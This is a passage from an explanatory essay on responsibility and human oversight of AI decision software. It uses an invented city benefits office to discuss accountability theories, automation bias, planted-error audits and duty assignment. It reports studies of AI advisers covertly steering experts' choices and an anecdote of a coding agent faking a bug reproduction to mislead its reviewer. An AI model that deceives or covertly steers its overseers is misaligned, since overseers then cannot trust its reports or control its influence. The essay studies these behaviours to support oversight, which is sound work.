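Kiener (2022) argues in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* that people can take on responsibility by declaring it, much as they give permission by consenting. The head of the benefits office could declare, either beforehand or after something goes wrong, that she will answer for every payment the software stops. Kiener rejects an earlier proposal by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, under which a military commander would accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon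 did. In Kiener's account, the declaration creates only a duty to answer. The head of the office would owe the mother an explanation but would not deserve punishment for a mistake she couldn't have foreseen.

A city could abuse this by having a junior clerk make the declaration, which would be of little use unless the clerk could find out what had happened and put it right. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, also argues that the real difficulty with AI is that so many people are responsible. That fits the benefits office quite well, since the mother could easily name people who could have prevented her loss but might struggle to get any of them to deal with it.

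In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He considers tragic choices, in which every option wrongs somebody. Suppose an emergency fund can save only one of two families from eviction. An official who chooses between them may feel guilty for years, and Danaher thinks delegating such a choice to a machine can spare people some of that burden. The argument is humane, but it applies to few of the city's cases. The mother was entitled to her money, so the choice wasn't tragic, and sparing the official's feelings would have been no reason to leave it to software. Even with the emergency fund, somebody would have to decide how the machine should rank the families.

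### Tracking and tracing

The idea of meaningful human control began in debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned it into a general theory with two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system to follow the relevant human reasons, and tracing requires that its acts trace back to a person who understands them. Here "system" includes the staff and procedures as well as the software.

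*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. The paper also distinguishes near reasons, such as a reason to slow down or change lanes, from distant ones, such as a driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car may respond perfectly to every near reason and still ignore the driver's plan.

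The benefits software tracked the near reason, because it would have left the payment alone if the record had shown no job. But it failed to track the distant reason, which was that the city wants to pay families who are entitled to the money. Although the mother had lost her job, this did not affect the decision because nobody had updated the record. A phone call from an official would be enough to make the arrangement as a whole respond to the facts, without the software having to understand poverty.

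Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can and cannot do, knows that others may fairly hold them responsible for it, and can fulfil that role. It isn't enough for these qualities to be split between people, such as an engineer who knows that the software misreads old job records but regards wrongful stops as the city's business, and an official who cares about the families but doesn't know about the fault.

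Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that a car driving itself on a dedicated lane, with readable signs and predictable traffic, could be under meaningful human control. By the same standard, an official who approves every stop may lack that control.

### Questions for an assessor

An auditor visiting the benefits office could turn the two conditions into five questions. The first two test tracking and the others test tracing:

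1. If a fact that matters changed, would the decision change? The auditor can feed in test families whose jobs have ended but whose records still show them, and see how many keep their payments.
2. Whose aims win when aims conflict? If the rules put accuracy first but managers reward officials for speed, the office is probably following the managers.
3. Who can describe how the software goes wrong? That person should be able to name its common errors without ringing the supplier.
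4. Could that person have prevented this decision with the time and powers they had? Records of what happened when somebody tried are better evidence than a job description.
5. Does that person know that they answer for it, and have they accepted this?

Suppose the city has five officials to handle 500 recommendations a day. Each gets 100, which leaves four and a half minutes per case in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, an official can check 30 cases and must approve or reject the other 70 with little or no checking. She lacks control over those 70, and the manager who set the caseload is a better candidate for blame. She still has some responsibility, because she can choose the 30 sensibly and can tell somebody that the work is impossible, and her excuse gets weaker if she says nothing for a year.

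Another official has plenty of time but sees only a risk score. He can reject the recommendation, but the score gives him no good reason to. Adding an explanation of the score might not help, because it would accurately reflect the mother's record, which shows a job. He needs a source that doesn't depend on that record, such as the dismissal letter or the mother herself. Until he has one, the people who designed his screen are more responsible than he is.

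A third official reads the letter and knows stopping the payment is wrong, but she can only refer the case to a supervisor, and the payment stops while the case waits. She meets the knowledge condition but lacks control. Once she has referred the case, she has done her part, and responsibility passes to the supervisor. The same would be true, though less visibly, if she had the formal power to reject recommendations but her manager marked her down every time she used it.

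### Feeling in control

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) gives the auditor a reason to be cautious about simply asking the officials whether they feel responsible. In the study, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Six possible actions appeared each time. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system left all six available or blocked some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever the participant chose.

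People left with one action felt less responsible for a crash than people with more options did, and felt they had less knowledge and less influence over the outcome. This seems right, because they had no alternative action. Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in under 2% of decisions, probably because it could not save the drone. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six.

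In the last emergency, however, no button could have prevented the crash, so people with several buttons had no more control over the outcome than people with one. A city could therefore make its officials feel responsible by giving them a second button, even if it did nothing. Faas and colleagues call such options pseudo-choices and say they should not count as human oversight.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator study in which 24 drivers were in charge of a partly automated car that overtook slower traffic on a two-way road. In every automated trip, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist, gave no warning and steered towards a collision unless the driver intervened. Some trips used shared control, in which the driver and the automation both turned the wheel, and others used traded control, in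 which the driver took over by pushing hard enough on the wheel. After each trip, drivers rated from 1 to 10 how much they felt in control, how responsible they felt and how well they understood the car.

With shared control, drivers reacted faster, intervened more often, needed less force and kept a larger safety margin from the motorcyclist. Exploratory comparisons suggested that they also felt more in control and understood the car better. These are good reasons to have a person share control of a task, at least when the person is better at it than the machine, as the experiment ensured.

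Measuring control through drivers' impressions worked less well. The researchers predicted 15 links between what drivers did and how they felt, but the data confirmed only one. The more a driver's steering conflicted with the automation's, the less the driver felt that the car understood them, although the car was only following a recorded path and could not understand anyone. Drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure felt more in control, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Drivers also gave high ratings for responsibility under both kinds of control, even though they had no brake or accelerator.

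The researchers had told participants to intervene if the car behaved unsafely. That instruction seems to have been enough to make them feel responsible, whether or not the car let them intervene. The study had 24 young participants, nearly all from one university community, so it is mainly a trial of the method, and George and colleagues present it that way. They also acknowledge that feeling in control does not prove that a person is in control. In the benefits office, the auditor should ask officials what they feel but rely more on the timings, the test families and the record of rejected recommendations.

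### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" and developed it in a 2019 article. It describes a situation in which the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person who takes the blame protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

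In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with an operator on board, and its sensing system failed to identify the pedestrian in time. Prosecutors later charged the operator. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain that the prosecution relied on a narrow idea of control, under which the operator was in control because the car would have responded to her commands. They also trace the crash to the plans of Uber, which chose to test features that were not yet safe on public roads, and of Arizona's authorities, who allowed the tests because they wanted to attract technology companies.

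The operator was partly to blame. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and she could have braked. They also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to counter people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The company had cut the crew from two people to one. The operator had some control, but Uber's decisions affected how likely she was to use it.

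An official in the benefits office would be in an even weaker position. She has done nothing like watching her phone, yet her name is on every stop. The auditor can look for a crumple zone by comparing who gets disciplined after wrongful stops with who could have prevented them. If officials receive warnings while the caseload and the screen stay the same, the city is probably using its staff to absorb blame. The city needs to add the names of the people who set the caseload and chose the software. It should also keep the officials' names, because without them the mother would have even more trouble finding somebody to answer her.

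### A theorem about accountability

All of this assumes that careful assessors can share out responsibility if they look hard enough. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that in some groups of people and AI systems, no fair way of sharing it exists. They model such a group as a network in which each member can influence others, and set four axioms for sharing responsibility for any type of outcome:

- **Attributability:** only members who helped cause the outcome get a share.
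- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome when they acted.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member's share is large enough to matter.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1, so no responsibility is left over.

Trouble arises when people and AI systems form a loop, in which each member influences the next and the last influences the first. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an AI system's autonomy by multiplying two fractions. One is how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let A be the lowest autonomy of any AI system in the loop. They argue that no member can foresee an outcome produced by the loop with a probability above 1 − A, so no member can have a larger share than that. In a loop with k members, the shares can reach 1 only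 if

k × (1 − A) ≥ 1, which means A ≤ 1 − 1/k

This limit is called the Accountability Horizon. For a loop of three members, it is about 0.67. If the system's autonomy, A, is 0.7, each member can take at most 0.3 of the responsibility. Their shares add up to at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. More audits would not help unless they reduced the system's autonomy. A worked example about an invented trading firm has an A of 0.621, just below the limit. The theorem doesn't apply to a one-way process, where people review the AI's output and nothing flows back to it, because there is no loop.

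The benefits office runs such a one-way process as long as the software only recommends and an official decides. If the software adjusted itself to each approval, the software and the official would form a loop with a limit of 0.5. The city would still be well below that limit, because officials reject 680 of the 10,000 recommendations. Roughly 7% of what the software proposes therefore falls outside what they would approve, so A could hardly exceed 0.07.

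Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest estimating the measure from past approvals and rejections, but this could give the best score to the office with the least human control. If exhausted officials approved everything, the software would seem to have no autonomy.

The limit on foresight is harder to defend. If a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger, he can foresee a death with a probability of one in six. The foreseeability axiom therefore gives him at most a sixth of the responsibility. If nobody else helped cause the death, the rest belongs to no one, so the axioms clash even with no AI and no loop. Most people would hold the man fully responsible because he knew about the risk and had no right to take it.

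Like Matthias's argument, the proof doesn't adequately justify the step from unpredictable machines to unforeseeable harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated networks and found no exceptions. They acknowledge that this checks the model's consistency but not whether it describes real organisations.

Even staying below the limit would not satisfy UNESCO's principle, because the model can assign some of the responsibility to AI systems. In the paper's hospital example, a doctor forms a loop with two AI systems and A is 0.175, so the model can assign the doctor at most 82.5% of the responsibility. The rest goes to the software.

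The model also leaves out organisations as members. Tibebu and Shemtaga note that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have helped cause the outcome. The city as a whole can already be held legally responsible, so the theorem does little to weaken the mother's claim against it. The theorem is more relevant to the official, who may be unable to foresee the results of her approvals when she works in a tight loop with fast-changing software. If the city wants to hold her responsible for those approvals, it could retrain the software at fixed intervals and test each new version before she uses it.

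## Setting up human review that changes outcomes

An official with the time, knowledge and power to reject a recommendation can still approve one that she would have rejected from the file alone. In the invented figures, officials keep payments going for 300 of the 600 wrongly flagged families when they judge the files unaided, but for only 240 when they see the software's recommendation. The advice therefore causes 60 more families to wrongly lose their payments each month, although it also prevents 260 wrongly continued payments. The city needs a form of review that keeps most of that benefit while fewer of those 60 families lose their payments.

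### How review goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence against it, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. Psychologists studied it in pilots in the 1990s, and in 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues demonstrated it in breast screening. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, and showed them suggested grades that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were correct 82% and 46% of the time, so even long experience protected them only partly.

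Teaching people about AI may not be enough either. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors who use AI, Sánchez (2026) cites a trial in which wrong AI advice misled physicians even though they had training in AI literacy. Sánchez also cautions that most evidence of harm comes from small or non-randomised studies.

Anchoring is a related problem that can occur without a machine. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described how people's judgements tend to stay close to the first figure they see. An official who sees the recommendation first starts from that answer and asks whether anything is wrong with it. She might reach a different answer if she started by asking whether the family was entitled to the money.

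Tiredness and the rarity of errors make both problems worse. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searched simulated baggage images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An official with 100 recommendations a day now sees about six wrongful stops. If the supplier cut the software's error rate to 1%, she would see one a day and would probably be worse at spotting it.

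Reviewers can also lose the skill they need to disagree with the AI. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Before their clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. After AI became routine, the rate fell to 22.4% in examinations they did without it. This was a single before-and-after study, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

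Finally, reviewers can only judge what they see. The software picks the 10,000 cases, and the screen shows the job record the software used. If the mother's dismissal letter is in another system, even a careful official may confirm the mistake.

### Doctors with a failing AI system

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI system going wrong. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to each classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests.

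The experiment had four blocks of ten recordings. The AI was right nine times in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and never in the last. The last block also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as another sign that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they gave their own. The others had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's.

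Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they were less accurate than the AI, which scored 90%. In the later blocks, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people working without it.

In the last block, participants who judged each recording before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer straight away. Their initial answers stayed about as accurate as before, so the recordings were no harder and people were replacing correct answers with the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

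Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had got worse. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

A real fault would probably be less extreme than an AI that is wrong every time, and doctors on a ward can examine the patient. Only 11 participants were experienced physicians, though experience made no difference to the results. Everyone completed the blocks in the same order, so tiredness could have affected the results, although the steady initial answers count against this. On the other hand, a busy ward has interruptions and time pressure that the laboratory did not.

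### Experts who followed an agent

An AI agent carries out a multi-step task with little or no approval between steps. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent does the calculations and gives advice while the expert makes the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption with 50 professional analysts and Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent.

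The analysts worked for an invented farming cooperative that offered its members an advice service. Its board would extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but hadn't defined productivity. Each analyst had to make four choices, and a competent person could defend either option in each:

- measure the crop per hectare, or per dollar of operating cost;
- compare how farms changed after joining, or compare farms directly and adjust for their differences;
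- estimate the effect on the farms that had joined, or on the whole membership;
- count every farm equally, or give bigger producers more weight.

For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, never to falsify data, and to give way if the evidence was clearly against it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

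They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Those who had given their choice before the agent did switched 60% of the time when it disagreed and 6% when it agreed. One analyst spent over 40 minutes reading the material and writing a plan, then accepted the agent's changes to two of the choices in a single line.

The effect on the final recommendation is less clear. The agent also had a randomly assigned view on whether to extend the service, which moved the analysts' recommendations by 17 percentage points, but this could be due to chance. The four earlier coin flips, however, predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. An agent could therefore influence the outcome through the method, even if the analyst paid close attention to the last step.

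When the researchers asked for reasons, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may still have been aware of its influence, because someone who finds an argument convincing can fairly give it as their reason. But Turner (2026) observes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. An auditor who read the analysts' explanations would have found sensible reasons and little sign that the agent had been involved.

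The study also has a result in the agent's favour. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) reports that three of the 50 analysts who used the agent made a serious error in method or code, compared with six of the 11 who worked without it. The typical time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. The 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or habits. With so few people, the true error rate without the agent could be anywhere from about a quarter to over four-fifths. This comparison therefore only suggests that the agent prevented mistakes, while the coin flips give good evidence that it swayed people's choices.

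The main finding also has limits. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the study used one task with artificial data, and that the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Many probably had no opinion for the agent to change. Officials who have handled benefits for ten years might resist the agent more, but IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) says that neither research experience nor education reliably reduced its influence.

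### Wrong advice and one-sided advice

The heart-sound recordings had right answers, so every time a doctor followed the failing AI, she made a mistake. The analysts' choices, such as whether to measure the crop per hectare, had no right answers, so an analyst's agreement with the agent can't be counted as an error. Most research on overreliance concerns situations like the doctors'. For example, a 2022 review for Microsoft by Samir Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu defined overreliance as accepting incorrect output from an AI system.

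In an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 people made everyday decisions with an AI adviser, such as which fitness tracker to buy. One option was better than the others, but two versions of the adviser had a hidden aim of promoting a worse one. These versions raised the odds that people preferred the worse option by a factor of roughly five to eight, yet in the financial decisions 87% of participants called one version helpful and 79% the other. The city can measure this kind of failure by counting how many families wrongly lose their money.

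Checking for errors does little about one-sided choices in an analysis. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) summarises research by Bertran and colleagues in which AI analysts given the same data and question reached conclusions that varied about as much as those of human research teams. A separate AI reviewer found most of the reports methodologically sound, but the researchers could still steer the conclusions by changing the analysts' model or persona. Similarly, in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned opposing beliefs often drew opposing conclusions from the same data.

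The benefits office faces both kinds of question. Whether the mother still has her old job is a factual question. But if her income varies, the office might average it over three months or 12, and each method favours some families. If the software always suggests 12 months and the officials nearly always agree, the city has a policy that no councillor chose, even though every official can give a good reason for it.

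AI agents tend to repeat the same choices. KIberblick reports that when researchers didn't assign Claude a view, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Different officials might disagree with each other, but if they all use the same model, the city can learn very little from their agreement.

To measure the software's influence, the city could also assign suggestions by coin flip. It would give officials closed files, and the software would suggest three months to half the officials and 12 months to the rest. If 80% chose 12 months when the software suggested it and 30% did when it suggested three, the suggestion would have raised the share choosing 12 months by 50 percentage points. Councillors could then set the period themselves, so that neither the officials nor the software would decide it.

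### Asking for a judgement first

The most popular remedy for anchoring is to make people decide before they see the advice. Schlicker and colleagues' results are strong evidence against relying on it alone. The results from the analysts support it slightly more. Across all four choices, the agent's view changed the outcome by 72 percentage points, but by only 53 among analysts who had already taken a side. The second figure comes from only 38 cases, and people who take a side early may already be more stubborn.

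In both experiments, the person who judged first could then change her mind. The city could instead keep the official's first answer and send the case to a colleague whenever that answer differed from the software's. The colleague would need to see the evidence without knowing which answer came from the software. In the invented figures, officials working alone disagree with the software in 1,000 cases. They would save 300 families from a wrongful stop and wrongly continue 700 payments. The colleague would not see the remaining 300 wrongful stops, because the software and the first official made the same mistake.

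Recording people's answers before they see the AI's is useful even if it doesn't improve decisions. Schlicker and colleagues needed these first answers to show that the doctors' unaided judgement remained sound. A city that records them can see how often its officials give up a correct answer, which it couldn't learn from the final decisions alone.

### Showing the other side and the uncertainty

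Herdağdelen and colleagues thought their agent's influence came from "making the case for only one option". In 39% of the choices, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The researchers proposed that agents give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first, but didn't test either idea.

There is some evidence from other settings that people judge better after seeing arguments for both sides. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without help. Any informative advice, even one-sided advice, would probably have produced part of this gain.

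In the mother's case, the screen might show "the tax record lists a job" beside "the record is five months old and nobody has confirmed it". The second line would give the official a reason to ring her. But software can write a persuasive case for almost any answer. If the evidence is overwhelming, a well-written argument for the weaker side could lead officials to reject more correct recommendations than the 440 they already reject. Showing both sides therefore works better for open questions, such as how to average an income, than for simple facts.

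Showing the software's confidence instead may not help, because people often use the figure badly. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI tool outperformed two-thirds of the participating radiologists. Seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, and they often overrode the tool when its confidence was high. In the mother's case, the figure would probably have been high too. The age of the record and the date of the last check would help the official more, because she can act on them.

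### Planting errors

Airports test their baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The city could do the same with recommendations that it knows to be wrong. Suppose it plants 50 in a month and the officials catch 20. The catch rate is 40%, but 50 cases is a small sample. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the catch rate and n the number of planted errors. This gives 0.40 ± 0.14, or about 26% to 54%. Applied to the software's 600 wrongful stops, the officials might be saving anywhere from about 160 to 320 families. With 200 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 33% to 47%. The city could get there in four months by adding up its monthly results, provided that nothing else had changed.

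An official who rejected everything would catch every planted error, so the city must also track how many correct recommendations its officials reject. They currently reject 440 out of 9,400, or nearly 5%.

The planted errors must resemble real ones. If the city plants an obvious error, such as a claimant recorded as born in 2090, the officials will catch it, but the city won't learn whether they would notice an outdated job record. Old cases that families won on appeal would make better tests. The city should change the names and prevent the test decisions from taking effect, so that a missed error never stops a real payment. It should use the results to judge how it organises the work, not to discipline the officials.

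Planting errors in files mainly measures how well officials catch them, though it may also improve their review, because errors become less rare and officials know that any file could be a test. Bono's phishing trial used the same method and showed how well the human check worked before anyone relied on it.

### Rotating staff and monitoring the software

People get worse at checking when they do it for long stretches. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps, and they began to miss more of them within half an hour. EU aviation rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing. The benefits office could have officials alternate review with phone calls and cases they decide without AI, which would give them both rest from checking and practice at deciding. Most of the evidence for this comes from research on watching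 and searching, so it is less certain how much rotation helps people who read files.

Rotation would not help the city detect that the software had started to fail, and a single official would struggle to notice. She can properly review 21 cases in a seven-hour day, at 20 minutes each. With the software's usual error rate of 6%, she should find about one wrongful stop. If the rate doubled, she would find two or three, which could easily be chance. Five officials reviewing 2,100 randomly chosen cases a month would find about 252 wrongful stops instead of 126, and anyone looking at the total would notice the increase.

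Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and AI companies should share accountability with doctors, because these organizations can track results across many patients and in particular groups. Sánchez gives an example where this kind of check was needed. Hospitals routinely used a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, without discovering how badly it performed. Outside researchers found that it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

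People and AI can work well together when the work is well organised. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which involved nearly 106,000 women, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan. Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard two readers, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI. The trial measured what happened to the women, which matters most, though it does not show that radiologists were immune to automation bias.

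### Reviewing the work of an AI agent

Agents make review harder because a single result may depend on hundreds of steps. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* acknowledges that users who have to approve each step sometimes stop paying attention to the requests. Anthropic's alternative, Plan Mode, lets the user edit and approve the whole plan before the agent starts.

This moves people's attention to the strategy, where they already make most of their decisions. In its economic research, Anthropic found that people using its coding agent made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry the plan out. But the analysts' four choices largely settled whether the cooperative should extend its service, and they could easily have looked like details of execution, so a plan is worth approving only if it shows the choices that could change the answer.

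In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), twenty professionals used an agent to complete a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the output, so they got less done. An office that rewards completed cases would push its staff to delegate more and check less.

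An agent can also produce the evidence that its reviewer relies on. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu describes asking an OpenAI coding agent to find the change that had introduced a bug. The agent named a change and made a convincing video of the software working before the change and failing after it. Luu had to repeat the test by hand on the real software to discover that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the failure. This is one anecdote about a 2025 model, and Luu still thought the agent had saved him a lot of time.

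Suppose the benefits office had an agent that collected records, wrote to employers and drafted the decision. The official would need to read some of the original replies herself, because the agent's summary would be part of the work she was reviewing. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, lists what a researcher should be able to check after handing over an analysis: the methods, the files the agent used, and whether somebody can reproduce the result. The official could also check which options the agent rejected and why.

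Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and two colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued in 2025 that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, because the risks to people grow as people hand over more control. They prefer systems that leave people some control. The experiments on review support their worry but also make these systems look less safe, since a person can have formal control of an agent and still follow its recommendations nearly every time.

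### Five reviewers and 10,000 cases

After meetings and training, each of the city's five officials has about 140 hours a month for review. Together they have 700 hours, which is 4.2 minutes for each of the 10,000 recommendations. A proper review, which includes opening the original records and phoning the family, takes 20 minutes. At that rate the officials can review 2,100 cases, and the other 7,900 don't get a proper review.

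Choosing the 2,100 cases at random would be worse than keeping the hurried checks. A random selection would include about 126 wrongful stops, so even perfect reviews would save only 126 families, while the hurried checks save 240. The city has to choose the cases where a mistake is most likely, such as those with old job records, or would do most harm, such as families behind on their rent. If those cases included 400 of the 600 wrongful stops and the officials caught 80% of them, they would save 320 families.

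The city then has to decide what happens to the rest. If it keeps paying those families until somebody reviews their cases, the queue will grow by 7,900 a month, so it would have to make the software recommend fewer stops. If it lets the stops go ahead, it has handed control of those cases to the software. It should say so in its letters, and the law may well treat those stops as automated decisions anyway.

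Giving every case 20 minutes would take 3,333 hours a month, or 24 officials. Using the separate first answers would be cheaper. An official who had not seen the recommendation would spend 4.2 minutes on each case, and a colleague would spend 20 minutes on each of the 1,000 disagreements. That comes to about 1,033 hours a month, or eight officials. It could save up to 300 families, if officials can judge a file alone in 4.2 minutes as accurately as in the invented figures. The city could test this before hiring anyone by running a month's trial with some planted errors.

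### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Requiring a person to review every decision may do harm beyond the errors that the person misses. In a 2022 article, Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, examined 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. The policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial software, because officials can defend it by pointing to the person who checks it. They also shift responsibility from the agencies that choose the software to the staff who operate it.

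The benefits office could easily fit this description. A councillor who would never let software cut off 10,000 families might agree to it if a manager promised that an official would approve each case. The manager could keep that promise even if officials spent 4.2 minutes on each case and caught 40% of the errors. The mother's letter would truthfully say that a member of staff had reviewed her case, which might discourage her from appealing.

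Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm for a decision, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives should then be able to examine and reject its case. This would have helped with HMRC's child benefit checks, where nobody had to justify moving the payroll check before the change took effect.

The proposal has drawbacks. A small council may not be able to afford good trials, and a long approval process could delay software that makes fewer mistakes than the council's staff. Elected representatives can also approve a bad system after reading all the evidence. And even imperfect review keeps another 240 families a month from losing their money.

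None of this fulfils the promise that made the software acceptable. If the manager wants councillors to count review as a safeguard, she should bring them the catch rate, its margin of error and the minutes spent per case. Without those figures, the councillors should decide as though the software will act alone.

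## Assigning duties and keeping records before harm occurs

In many offices, nobody is assigned to measure the catch rate that the manager must report to councillors. Offices should decide who does what before the software handles its first case, because afterwards everyone involved has a reason to understate their own role.

The main rule for assigning duties is that people should answer only for what they have the power, information and time to affect. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) similarly advises companies whose AI agents write software to assign responsibility only where control exists.

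The rule doesn't excuse a manager who never asks for the error rate, because she could have learned it. If an important duty falls to someone who lacks the power, information or time for it, the city has to supply what is missing, give the duty to somebody else or stop using the software for that task.

The rule also limits how much responsibility the software company can shift to the city. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less powerful and badly placed to spot the risks. The city can't know how the software reads a job record unless the company explains it. If a contract makes the city responsible for "all outputs" but keeps the design secret, the city lacks the information it needs to carry out that duty.

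### Who does what in the benefits office

The city's assignment might look like this:

| Who | Answers for | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| Software company (provider) | How the software reads records, and warning the city about known faults and updates | Reports of wrongful stops from the city |
| City council | Approving the use of the software, and deciding how much worse a wrongful stop is than a wrongly continued payment | Test results for officials, software and both together |
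| Head of the benefits office | Running the software and keeping it running, its limits, and explanations to families | Monthly error figures, and power to suspend the contract |
| Operations manager | Caseloads, the design of the screen, and switching the software off | The catch rate, and power to reduce the number of recommendations |
| Reviewing official | The cases she had time to check, and reporting faults | The original records, 20 minutes a case, and power to keep a payment going |
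| Analyst | The random samples and planted errors | Access to the data, and a manager outside the benefits office |

The operations manager, or a named deputy when she is away, should be able to switch the software off without asking anyone. A false alarm does little harm, because a day without the software delays about 470 correct stops that the city can catch up on later. Restarting the software is a more serious decision, because whoever does so is vouching that the fault has gone. Only the head of the office should restart it, after the analyst has checked a new sample.

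The city must also be able to turn off the software without stopping families' payments. If the same software releases the payments it approves, turning it off could stop everyone's payments, so the city should try the shutdown on test accounts first.

An audit should also test whether officials can stop an action they reject. Jarmak points out that an advisory review can record a rejection without stopping the action. The official who could only refer a doubtful case to her supervisor, while the payment stopped anyway, had only this kind of review. An auditor can reject a dummy recommendation to stop a payment and see whether the payment continues.

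The council's approval should name the people who gave it, list the evidence they saw and set an end date. Without an end date, the approval can stay in force after everyone who understood it has left. Somebody must also check that the law allows the city to use the software this way. In *AI and Public Law*, Lord Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, calls this the first question for a public body. He warns that a legal power to delegate decisions to officials does not necessarily cover delegating them to a machine.

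The software treated the job listed in the mother's record as current, although the record was five months old. The head of the office is responsible for running the software without an age limit if the company had told the city that it ignores the age of a record, but the company is responsible if it knew this and didn't tell the city. The city can't assign duties to the agency that failed to update the record, but it can ask that agency to include the date of the last check with every record.

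### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes part of this assignment compulsory. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or to reduce or withdraw them. The Act has some exceptions for minor tasks, but software that recommends cutting off a family would almost certainly count. Four articles matter most here:

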